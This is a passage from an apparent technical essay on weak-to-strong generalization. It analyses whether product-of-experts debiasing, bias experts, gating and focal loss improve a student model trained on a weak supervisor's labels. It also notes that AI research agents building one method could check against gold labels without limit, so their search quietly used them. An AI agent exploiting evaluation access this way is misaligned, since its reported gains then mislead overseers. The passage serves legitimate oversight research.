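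Label accuracy alone is also a poor way to judge the weights because it ignores coverage. Hard examples can teach a student things that easy ones cannot, but the supervisor tends to be unsure about them. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied training a student only on confident labels. Their supervisors sampled ten solutions to each maths problem, and confidence was the share that agreed on the most common answer. Raising the confidence threshold made the remaining labels more accurate but lowered the average difficulty of the problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. The share of problems about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

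Strict filtering helped the student less than mild filtering did. The table shows how accurately a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, trained on labels from a 7-billion-parameter supervisor, solved 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Labels used for training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 16.8% |
| Confidence threshold of 30% | 21.2% |
| Threshold of 40% | 19.6% |
| Threshold of 50% | 17.6% |

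Removing only the least confident labels helped most. Stricter thresholds left cleaner labels but produced smaller gains, and most of the gain disappeared at the 50% threshold. On a larger test set of 5,000 problems, accuracy fell in the same order, from 20.0% to 17.6% and then 16.8%.

The product gives more weight to examples the supervisor is unsure about, but this may not protect the student from this loss. Shi and colleagues also found that hard problems need reliable labels to be useful. In an experiment with Llama 3 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trained student answered the problems that a 60% threshold had removed. Adding these problems back with only the student's confident answers raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.5%, while adding all of its answers lowered accuracy to 78.8%. The product doesn't improve the labels on hard problems, which still come from the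 unsure supervisor.

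## Reducing the supervisor's weight in the product

The plain product counts the supervisor's prediction at full strength, which leaves a student trained on soft labels with no preference between classes. Researchers who use bias experts with gold labels have several ways of adjusting the expert's influence, all of which would be easy to apply here. But when the supervisor also wrote the labels, reducing its weight below full strength makes the student a less confident copy of the supervisor, and raising it above full strength can produce a student that contradicts the supervisor on every example.

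### Raising the expert's probabilities to a power

The simplest adjustment raises the expert's probabilities to a power β before multiplying:

q_k = s_k^β p_k / Σ_j s_j^β p_j

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the plain product. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when q equals s, which requires

p_k ∝ s_k^(1−β)

When β is below 1, the student ranks the classes as the supervisor does, but with less confidence. At 1, the student's distribution is uniform, as derived earlier. Above 1, the exponent is negative, so the supervisor's least likely class becomes the student's most likely. The table shows results for the supervisor's more likely class when the supervisor gives its two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

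| β | Expert's probability | Student's best probability, soft labels | Push on an undecided student, hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A student that reaches the optimum for β = 0.5 gives the supervisor's answer on every training example, so it is as accurate as the supervisor on those examples. At β = 1.5 it always gives the other answer, so if the supervisor is right 75% of the time, the student is right 25% of the time. Hard labels don't cause this reversal, because each one still pushes the student towards the supervisor's answer, even if only weakly.

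A smaller exponent also changes how quickly the student switches from its own answers to the supervisor's. If the student starts with a probability of 0.12 for the supervisor's answer, ordinary soft-label training takes 3.4 units of time, measured as before, to raise that probability to 0.50, while training with β = 0.5 takes 6.2. The extra 2.8 units help preserve the student's answer if the supervisor is wrong, but delay the correction by the same amount if the supervisor is right.

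Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a number T before the softmax, is equivalent to setting β to 1/T. Xiong and colleagues use it to calibrate bias experts. With an expert trained on a small sample of MultiNLI, it raised the main model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.1% on MultiNLI and from 69.0% to 69.9% on HANS. They also prove that, with two classes, the best main model predicts the less likely label exactly when the expert gives the more likely label a higher probability than the label distribution does. If the labels follow s and the expert is s^β, this happens exactly when β is above 1.

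Recalibrating only the labels can therefore harm the student. Suppose the supervisor is overconfident, and its developers soften its labels with T = 1.5 but leave the expert unchanged. The training loss is then lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to s^(−1/3). The student gives a probability of 0.32 to an answer that the supervisor originally gave 0.90.

The weak labels can't show which β to use. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried strengths from 0.4 to 5 when they transferred models to new datasets, and chose among them using labelled development data from each dataset. Held-out weak labels would be a poor substitute because every β below 1 leads to the supervisor's answers, and the student predicts the weak labels best at β = 0, where the expert has no effect.

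Utama and colleagues use a procedure they call annealing, which lowers the exponent steadily during training from 1 to a minimum, usually 0.8, so that the main model gradually learns from examples the expert had discounted. Annealing raised accuracy on MultiNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% and lowered it on HANS from 68.5% to 66.8%. In a separate experiment on question pairs, lowering the minimum to 0 brought the model's results back to those of ordinary training. With the supervisor's soft labels, the same schedule would first pull the student towards having no preference and then back towards the supervisor's answers. At the final exponent of 0.8, the student's optimal probability for an answer is 0.61 when the supervisor's is 0.90.

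### Adding ordinary cross-entropy

Sanh and colleagues instead keep the full expert and add ordinary cross-entropy to the loss, with a weight of 1.0 on the product's loss and 0.3 on the ordinary loss. With gold labels, this raised MultiNLI accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3%. They point out that the mixture resembles annealing, because as the expert's exponent falls, the expert becomes uniform and the product's loss turns into the ordinary one.

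Let λ be the weight on ordinary cross-entropy. With the supervisor's soft labels, the gradient is zero when

λ(p_k − s_k) + (q_k − s_k) = 0

Writing Z for Σ_j s_j p_j and solving for p_k gives

p_k = (1 + λ) Z s_k / (λZ + s_k)

The right-hand side increases with s_k, so the student ranks the classes in the same order as the supervisor for any number of classes. The student's probabilities are less extreme because s_k also appears in the denominator. For a supervisor probability of 0.90, the student's optimum is 0.71 with the published weight of 0.3. Sanh and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 1.9, which would give optima from 0.60 to 0.86 without changing any of the student's answers.

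With hard labels, the mixture gives an undecided student a push of 0.5λ + (1 − c). The first term is the same for every example, so it reduces the relative difference in push between low-confidence and high-confidence labels. At λ = 0.3, a label with confidence 0.60 pushes 2.8 times as hard as one with confidence 0.95, compared with 8 times in the plain product.

### A gate that learns when to trust the expert

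A fixed weight treats the expert as equally reliable on every example. The problem appears in the synthetic dataset, built from MultiNLI, where Clark and colleagues found that the main model cancelled out its expert. They added one token before each hypothesis and one after it. In 80% of the examples, the first token named a class, correctly 90% of the time, and the last was a "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the last was a "1". The expert received only the first token, so it was just as confident when that token was random.

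The main model received both tokens, and when the final token was "1", it subtracted the expert's prediction from its own output. It still did this at test time, when the expert was absent, so the class named by a random token received only 22.5%.

Their remedy, called the learned-mixin, multiplies the expert's log-probabilities by a gate g(x), which the main model computes from its last hidden layer:

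q = softmax(log p + g(x) log s)

The gate is an exponent like β, but it can differ between examples. A softplus function keeps it from going negative. In the experiment, it fell to 0.00 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The class named by a random token then received 34.5%, close to the correct value of one third. When Clark and colleagues randomized the first token throughout the test set, accuracy was 63.2% with ordinary training, 71.9% with the plain product and 75.8% with the gate.

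The gate could learn this from the dataset's labels because the expert matched them no more often than chance on the marked examples. On questions about images, too, the gate's value had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the expert's expected accuracy. If the labels are the supervisor's own hard labels, the expert matches them all, so raising the gate lowers the loss on every example.

With the supervisor's soft labels, the gate has no single best value. Any g gives the same minimum loss if the student's probabilities are proportional to s^(1−g). For example, the product fits the labels perfectly with a gate of 0 and a student that copies the supervisor, or with a gate of 2 and a student whose probabilities are inversely proportional to the supervisor's. The solution that training approaches depends on the starting values and on how quickly the gate and the student learn, not on the accuracy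 of the labels.

Clark and colleagues also found that the gate could collapse even with gold labels. The main model learns the bias and the gate falls to near zero, so training is effectively ordinary. To prevent this, they added a penalty proportional to the entropy of the gated expert's distribution, which is lower when the distribution is more concentrated. On SQuAD passages with misleading sentences, the penalty raised the average gate from 0.13 to 5.16 and the F1 score from 42.3 to 51.8. They chose the penalty's strength using the test set, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

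Combined with the supervisor's soft labels, this penalty favors the reversed solution. Every gate value can fit the labels equally well, but the penalty keeps falling as the gate grows. When the supervisor's probability is 0.90, the student's optimum is 0.12 at a gate of 1.91 and about 0.0001 at 5.16. The same penalty that stops the main model from ignoring a crude shortcut would train the student here to contradict its supervisor with near certainty.

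### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also propose a method that uses the expert without forming a product. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's ordinary cross-entropy by

(1 − s_y)^γ

where s_y is the expert's probability for the label. A γ of 0 gives ordinary training, and larger values discount the expert's correct predictions more. With gold labels and an expert for word overlap, the default of γ = 2 raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.9% to 69.3%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.0%. A γ of 3 gave 72.0% and 82.8%.

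With the supervisor's hard labels, the weight is (1 − c)^γ. At γ = 1, an undecided student gets the same relative weights as in the plain product, and higher values of γ make the discount steeper. The next table shows the effect of each adjustment on the calibrated and reversed supervisors from the covariance test.

| Training on hard labels | Push from an unsure label relative to a confident one | Weighted share of wrong labels, calibrated | Weighted share of wrong labels, reversed |
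|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Product, β = 0.5 | 2.4 | 26.6% | 15.8% |
| Product plus 0.3 × ordinary | 2.8 | 27.6% | 15.3% |
| Plain product, or focal loss with γ = 1 | 8 | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 64 | 39.2% | 10.3% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 512 | 39.9% | 10.0% |

The settings control the size of the effect, but its direction depends on where the supervisor makes its errors. At γ = 3, the student learns almost entirely from labels the supervisor was unsure about, so the share of wrong labels it learns from approaches the error rate in that group. For the calibrated supervisor, halving the exponent or adding cross-entropy does less damage than the plain product but more than ordinary training, which does none.

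Sampled labels bring back the reversal. Class k is drawn with a frequency of s_k and then has a weight of (1 − s_k)^γ, so the student's best probabilities satisfy

p_k ∝ s_k (1 − s_k)^γ

With two classes, the student's log-odds for the supervisor's answer are (1 − γ)u, the same formula as for the exponent, with γ in place of β. At the default of γ = 2, if the supervisor assigns its answer a probability of 0.90, the student assigns that answer a probability of 0.10.

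### Where useful disagreement can come from

No setting of these methods can identify which labels are wrong, so that information has to come from another source. *Trust Functions* uses gold labels from a related dataset to train a small network that predicts, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether a weak label is right. It then keeps only the labels with the highest scores. On multiple-choice questions, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 87.1% when trained on these labels, 87.0% when trained on gold labels, and 86.0% when trained on a random selection of weak labels. Training on the labels on which the supervisor was most confident gave 85.7%. Across all eight pairs of supervisor and student, selecting by confidence gave scores within half a point of random selection.

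Without gold labels, useful disagreement has to come from what the student already knows or from limits on how closely it fits the labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes the first source in a task that requires an easy skill and a hard one. The supervisor learns only the easy skill, and the student has the hard one from pretraining. The student can then learn the easy skill from imperfect labels and end up with both, but too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard one. Lang and colleagues describe the second source, limited fitting, and neither source needs a bias expert.

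One method from Wen and colleagues combines the weak label with the pretrained student's own preference between the two answers, measured before any fine-tuning. It estimates how reliable the weak label is, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the weak label is A, the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such pairs whichever answer is better, and the student gives A a probability of 0.20. The combined odds for A are (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8), or a probability of 0.37, so the training target favors B. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.69 and the target would favor A. Like product-of-experts training, this method multiplies two models' judgments, but the student learns the result as its label, whereas a bias expert is removed from the product at test time.

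The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chatbot answers, compared with 0.23 for the best baseline the researchers tuned by hand. The AI agents that developed it could have their predictions scored against gold labels as often as they liked, so the search used gold labels indirectly. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on a larger production model, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. By their measure, the model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

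## Choosing a different bias expert or a different label source

Product-of-experts training needs some labels that contradict the bias expert, and those labels must be at least as reliable as the ones that agree with it. When the weak supervisor is the bias expert, its own hard labels never contradict it. Developers can introduce disagreement by training on gold labels, or by keeping the weak labels and replacing the supervisor with a bias expert that predicts them less accurately. The new expert could capture one suspected bias, the simplest patterns in the supervisor's labels, or the judgments of a second supervisor.

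### Gold labels with the supervisor as the expert

A developer with a few hundred gold labels can train the student on those and keep the supervisor as the expert. If the supervisor has 0.95 confidence in an answer and the gold label matches it, an undecided student gets a push of 0.05 towards that answer. If the gold label contradicts it, the push is 0.95 in the other direction, 19 times as large.

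When the supervisor is calibrated, right answers at this confidence are also 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the pushes cancel on average. The student then learns only from features that show where the supervisor is more or less reliable than its confidence suggests. According to a result by Xiong and colleagues, the student's best probabilities are proportional to the true probabilities divided by the supervisor's. The table shows this for three invented kinds of answer pair, all with the supervisor preferring answer A at a confidence of 0.95.

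| Kind of pair | How often A is better | Student's probability for A | Student and supervisor multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of similar length | 95% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| A is much longer | 70% | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Only A addresses the question | 99% | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The student has learned to correct the supervisor rather than to do the task. Without the supervisor, it guesses when the answers have similar lengths, and it rejects an answer that is much longer, even though that answer is usually better. The usual practice of dropping the expert at test time would therefore lose everything the supervisor got right.

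Keeping the supervisor at test time solves this problem and turns the method into a form of boosting. Boosting trains models in sequence, each concentrating on the mistakes of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs to make a prediction. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits, so training the student in the product amounts to one round of boosting on top of the supervisor. But the combined model keeps the supervisor's mistakes wherever the student hasn't learned to correct them. If the supervisor gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence, the student has to give the right answer more than 95% probability to overturn it.

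This arrangement is worthwhile only if the supervisor knows something that the student doesn't already know and can't learn from the gold labels alone. That seems to happen, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that weak supervisors add knowledge of their own as well as eliciting what the student already knows. Li and Cai analyze a related method, which uses gold labels to choose how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. In their linear setting, this beats every method that uses gold labels alone when there are few gold labels relative to the task's complexity and the best mixture of supervisors captures most of the right answer. The advantage disappears as gold labels accumulate, because even the best mixture has errors that reweighting can't remove.

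A small gold set also contains few of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is calibrated and labels 300 of the gold examples with a confidence of 0.95. About 15 of those labels are wrong, and those 15 examples supply half of the group's total push. Sanh and colleagues call training with so few expert errors a "few-shot regime". A large student could memorize 15 examples, so the developer would need to set aside other gold labels to decide when to stop training.

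### An expert for one suspected bias

If developers suspect that the supervisor overrates long answers, they can train a small classifier to predict the supervisor's labels from only the lengths of the two answers. This classifier becomes the bias expert, and the student still trains on the weak labels.

Suppose the supervisor picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs, so the expert always gives that answer a probability of 0.7. If the student starts by giving both answers a probability of 0.5, each label would produce a gradient of 0.5 on its logit without the expert. With the expert, a label for the longer answer produces a gradient of 0.3 (0.6 times as large), and a label for the shorter answer produces one of 0.7 (1.4 times as large). In 1,000 pairs, the 700 labels for the longer answer have a total gradient of 210, and so do the 300 for the shorter one, in the opposite direction. Length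 alone therefore no longer moves the student either way, and it has to learn from other features.

This makes the labels cleaner only if the labels that favor the shorter answer are more reliable than those that favor the longer one. The next table compares three invented supervisors that each pick the longer answer 700 times in 1,000.

| | Strong length bias | Mild length bias | No length bias |
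|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is better | 500 | 650 | 700 |
| Wrong among the 700 labels for the longer answer | 250 (36%) | 150 (21%) | 100 (14%) |
| Wrong among the 300 labels for the shorter answer | 50 (17%) | 100 (33%) | 100 (33%) |
| Plain share of wrong labels | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Weighted share of wrong labels | 26% | 27% | 24% |

The supervisor in the middle column overrates length, but discounting length still makes its labels worse. With a 70–30 split, the discount helps only if mistakes favoring the longer answer outnumber mistakes favoring the shorter one by more than 7 to 3. Developers can estimate both error rates from a gold sample of each group, as in the covariance test. The student in the middle column could still benefit from the discount if the mistakes about length are easy to copy and the other mistakes are scattered.

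Real data could resemble any of the three columns. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 common preference datasets. People may overrate length, but longer answers may also contain more useful information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five language-model judges leaned towards longer answers, GPT-4o had almost no length preference, and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, the judges picked the more complete answer 92–100% of the time. On pairs like these, nearly all the labels that favour the longer answer are correct.

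Removing the influence of length can therefore reduce a reward model's accuracy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) balanced three preference datasets so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. Their reward models' accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on general questions, from 70% to 61.9% on technical ones and from 80% to 73.1% on dialogues. Some of this loss may be harmless, since the test labels also slightly favored longer answers.

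Corrections can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested reward models on school maths problems, each with one wrong answer and two correct ones of about 170 and 480 words. An older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse with the long answer and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to it. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing a single direction from the models' internal activations, but that didn't work well for the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. A bias of that kind would probably be hard to isolate in a simple expert too.

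Length experts have a mixed record even with human labels. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built one from the lengths of the premise and hypothesis. It was right on only 41.3% of MultiNLI, about 6 points better than always guessing the most common label. The table shows the accuracy of BERT trained in a product with this expert, and with two other experts added.

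| Bias experts | MultiNLI | HANS | Test with mismatched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 63.8% | 82.2% |
| Length | 80.9% | 59.5% | 82.7% |
| Length, word overlap and hypothesis only | 81.2% | 61.5% | 79.9% |

The length expert barely improved accuracy on the test it was meant for and lowered it on the other two. BERT with all three experts, one for each suspected bias, did worse on every test than BERT with none. Liu and colleagues got better results by training a separate model against each bias, using example weights instead of a product, and then combining the models' predictions.

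The expert's input should contain only the suspected bias. Shen and colleagues' noisy full-text expert matched human preferences almost as often as the main model did, with a gap of less than one point at every model size from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, so it had probably learned much more than length. A classifier that receives only the two responses' word counts can't learn anything except length, and it doesn't have to assume a linear relation between length and preference. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a small model to the curve relating length to a reward model's score.

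### A shallow expert trained on the weak labels

When developers have no particular bias in mind, they can adapt the method of Utama and colleagues by training a shallow expert on a small random sample of the weak labels. This expert would learn the supervisor's simplest labeling patterns.

Utama and colleagues train their expert for several passes because a single pass leaves it too unsure. After one pass through 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one third expected from guessing among three classes. Three passes through 2,000 examples made it much more confident. They then apply the expert only to examples outside its training sample, because it may have memorized the labels it trained on. To get predictions for a whole dataset, developers can use out-of-fold prediction, which divides the dataset into parts and predicts the labels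 in each part with a model trained on a sample from the others.

The resulting product emphasizes labels that depart from the supervisor's habits. Some departures are careful judgments, where something in the input outweighed the habit, and others are random slips. Suppose the shallow expert gives the habitual answer a probability of 0.9 on 1,000 pairs, and the supervisor follows the habit in 900 of them. For an undecided student, the gradient from each departure is then nine times as large as the gradient from a label that follows the habit.

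| | Sound habit | Poor habit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the habitual answer is better | 920 | 600 |
| Wrong among the 900 labels that follow the habit | 20 | 310 |
| Wrong among the 100 labels that depart from it | 40 | 10 |
| Plain share of wrong labels | 6% | 32% |
| Weighted share of wrong labels | 21% | 22% |

In the first column, 60 of the 100 departures are careful judgments, but the discount still more than triples the influence of wrong labels. The method reduces that influence only when the habit is so poor that the supervisor is more reliable departing from it than following it. If all the departures were random slips, nothing in the input would identify them, so the pushes would cancel and the student would learn nothing from these pairs until it began to memorize the slips.

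Even with human labels, the method substantially lowers performance on ordinary test data on some tasks. When Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognize duplicate questions, product-of-experts training raised its F1 score on non-duplicates with similar wording from 17.6 to 69.4, but lowered its score on duplicates in the ordinary test set from 87.9 to 77.4.

The shallow expert may also predict the weak labels too well. Utama and colleagues designed their recipe for labels written by many people. A single small model's labels are probably more regular, so the same recipe could produce a close copy of the supervisor, which would bring back the original problem. Developers could restrict the expert further by using a smaller model, less data or fewer passes over the data.

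A restricted expert can still be confident for reasons unrelated to a bias. Jeon and colleagues point out that when a classifier lowers the probability of one class, it has to raise the others. In natural language inference, a pair with no negation and little word overlap may therefore look like an easy neutral example because it lacks the signs of the other two classes.

### A second supervisor with different errors

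Another source of disagreement is a second weak model, with one model writing the labels and the other serving as the bias expert. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.80. The table shows the results for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.39, a figure from an experiment described below.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
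| Pairs on which the supervisors agree | 68% | 81% |
| Wrong labels when they agree | 6% | 13% |
| Wrong labels when they disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the labelling supervisor's errors that the expert also makes | 20% | 51% |
| Plain share of wrong labels | 20% | 20% |
| Weighted share of wrong labels | 35% | 31% |

The product pushes the student four times as hard towards a label when the supervisors disagree as when they agree. But if the supervisors are equally accurate, a label they disagree on is no more reliable than a coin toss. When they make the same error, the example looks easy, and the student is still pushed slightly towards the wrong label.

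Using the second supervisor as the expert makes the labels cleaner only if the first supervisor is right more often when the two disagree than when they agree. Suppose the first is right 90% of the time, the second is right 70% of the time, and the second makes every mistake the first does. The first is then right in every disagreement, and the discount lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to 8%. In that case, the first supervisor's labels serve the same purpose as the human labels in the original method.

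Kohli (2026) measured the correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by giving 1,000 natural language inference items to nine models from seven developers. The correct answer was the most common choice among 100 people, and the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. About half of the mistakes on these 51 items came from predicting contradiction too often. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

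Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges into an effective number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes and two are equivalent to 1.4. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so adding a second supervisor would bring the total to between 1.25 and about 1.7 votes, depending on which one is chosen. Established methods of weighting the votes did little to make up for the shared errors, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase, which could make a suitable second supervisor harder to find.

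A second supervisor is usually more useful as another vote on the labels than as a bias expert. In the example with independent errors, keeping only the labels on which the two supervisors agree would reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to 6%. With correlated errors, the share would fall to 13%. In both cases, the student would lose the examples on which the supervisors disagree, which may be the harder ones.

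Supervisors can also specialize. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) trained up to eight small image classifiers, each on its own share of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A student first learns from a general supervisor. The student's prediction for each image then determines which specialist labels it, and the student trains again on the new labels. The method also drops labels that differ too much from the student's predictions. With eight specialists, it recovered over 15% more of the performance gap than training with a single supervisor. Liu and Alahi tested only image recognition, where they knew each specialist's area of expertise in advance. These areas would be harder to define for specialists that judge chatbot answers.

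Without gold labels, comparing supervisors reveals only how their errors differ. Li and Cai construct two cases that can't be told apart without gold labels, even though the best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other. Choosing the weights takes relatively few gold labels, because the number needed grows with the number of supervisors rather than with the size of the student. Even the best weights don't remove errors that all the supervisors share and the student can learn. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* similarly attributes its negative result to bias in both the student's original training data and the weak labels, because mixing the two generally doesn't remove the bias.

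### Comparing the options

| Option | Information required | Errors it can reach | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels, supervisor as expert | A gold set that contains enough of the supervisor's errors | Errors with a recognizable pattern in the gold set | The student learns only a correction and needs the supervisor at test time |
| Weak labels, expert for one bias | A suspected bias and an input that isolates it | Errors caused by that bias | The student loses a useful clue if the suspected bias is often right |
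| Weak labels, shallow expert | Weak labels and a way to keep the expert simple | Errors caused by the supervisor's simplest habits | Random slips get the most weight |
| Weak labels, second supervisor as expert | Another supervisor with different errors | Errors that both supervisors make, which the discount weakens but cannot correct | Disagreements get the most weight, whichever supervisor is right |

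All three options that use weak labels need a gold sample to check whether labels that contradict the expert are more reliable than those that agree with it. Another weak model can't replace most of that sample. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for its biases can more than halve the number of gold labels needed.

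No published study appears to have tested any of the three weak-label options in a product of experts. The nearest recent evidence is from *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, whose remedy retrains the student on its most confident examples. The retraining uses the loss

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the student's probability for the weak label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies the ordinary gradient by p^q, so labels that the student finds unlikely count for less. A product with a bias expert does the reverse for labels that the expert finds unlikely.

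The remedy improved accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, training condition and model pair, with average relative gains of 4% to 12% on the four datasets. In the condition where the supervisor's training data had a shortcut and the student's had none, selecting confident examples added about 3 to 5 percentage points, while the special loss added 1 point or less. This selection tended to remove examples that broke the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. A supervisor that relies on the background is likely to mislabel those images, so removing them also removes wrong labels. A background-only bias expert would discount the same wrong labels, but also correct labels on ordinary images just as much.

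## Testing the method against other ways of training on weak labels

A trial of the method needs strong baselines that use the same weak labels, because several published methods already improve on plain training with them. It also needs controls that separate the effect of the supervisor's confidence from the effect of smaller gradients, because smaller gradients alone could produce a gain over plain training.

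The chat-preference task of Wen and colleagues is convenient for this test because they have released the datasets, baselines and code. Their training pairs come from two collections of judged chatbot answers, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They test on held-out pairs from the same collections and on pairs from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. A fine-tuning run takes less than two hours, so researchers can repeat each condition with several random seeds.

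The main condition should use hard labels, since soft labels would train the student towards giving every answer equal probability. One baseline should be the pretrained student with a good prompt and no further training, because a method that barely changes the student can look successful if the student could already answer many of the questions correctly.

### Plain training and the confidence loss

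Plain training should be run once with hard labels and once with soft labels. Otherwise, a difference between the two kinds of label could be mistaken for an effect of the expert.

The best-known improvement on plain training is the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which gives weight to the student's own answers. Let s be the supervisor's distribution and h the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The student trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the target

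(1 − α) s + α h

Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to a final value of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch falls on each side, which suits tasks with two equally common classes.

Suppose the supervisor gives answer A a probability of 0.80 and the student prefers B. Plain soft-label training would move the student's probability for A to 0.80. With α at 0.5, the target for A is only 0.40, so the student can keep its answer. If the student instead prefers A, the target at the same α is 0.90, which makes the student more confident than its supervisor. Early in training, while α is below 0.375, the target favors A even if the student prefers B. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence at the start, and the student's own answers gradually take over.

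With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and it lowered accuracy on some datasets.

Results with open models are more mixed. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter student on labels from GPT-2 and from a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the PGR on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense questions about a passage (CosmosQA).

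| Training | GPT-2: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | 1.8B: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Product confidence loss | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Selective training | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than the supervisor. The loss reinforces the answers the student gives early in training, so it probably lowers accuracy when many of those answers are wrong.

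Lang, Huang and Li propose selective training, shown in the last row. A classifier estimates whether the student knows the answer to each question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer, and otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The classifier learns from gold labels on a different dataset, so this method uses information that the other three lack.

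The product confidence loss is easy to mistake for product-of-experts training. Burns and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, where it beat plain training on two language tasks but did worse than their main loss. It multiplies the supervisor's probabilities by the student's, just as the bias expert does, but it uses the result q as the training target. The gradient is therefore p − q. For product-of-experts training on soft labels it is q − s, and the two add up to the ordinary gradient:

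(p − q) + (q − s) = p − s

The gradients of the two methods therefore add up to the ordinary gradient. When the student is undecided, q equals s, so the product confidence loss gives the whole ordinary gradient and training with the bias expert gives none. The next table shows the push towards an answer that the supervisor gives a probability of 0.80. A negative number is a push away from that answer.

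| Student's probability for the answer | Plain, soft label | Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | Product confidence loss | Bias expert, soft label | Bias expert, hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.03 |

Both confidence losses weaken the push on a student that firmly disagrees with its supervisor. In the first row, plain hard-label training gives a push of 0.88. The confidence losses cut this by more than half, while the bias expert with hard labels cuts it only to 0.65. The confidence losses adjust a label's influence using the student's own predictions, whereas the bias expert mainly uses the supervisor's confidence.

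Two further baselines are easy to add. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of all the answers, good and bad, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the gold-trained ceiling model got the same extra training. Xu and colleagues propose a loss that mixes standard cross-entropy with a version that swaps the prediction and the target. The mixture depends on the supervisor's confidence, so this loss is another way to use the same information without a bias expert.

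### Methods from Anthropic's automated study

Wen and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own starting direction. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods by hand: plain training on weak labels, training on confident weak labels only, eliciting the student's answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best of these methods reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

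Three of the agents' simpler methods use the supervisor's confidence and so bear directly on the discount.

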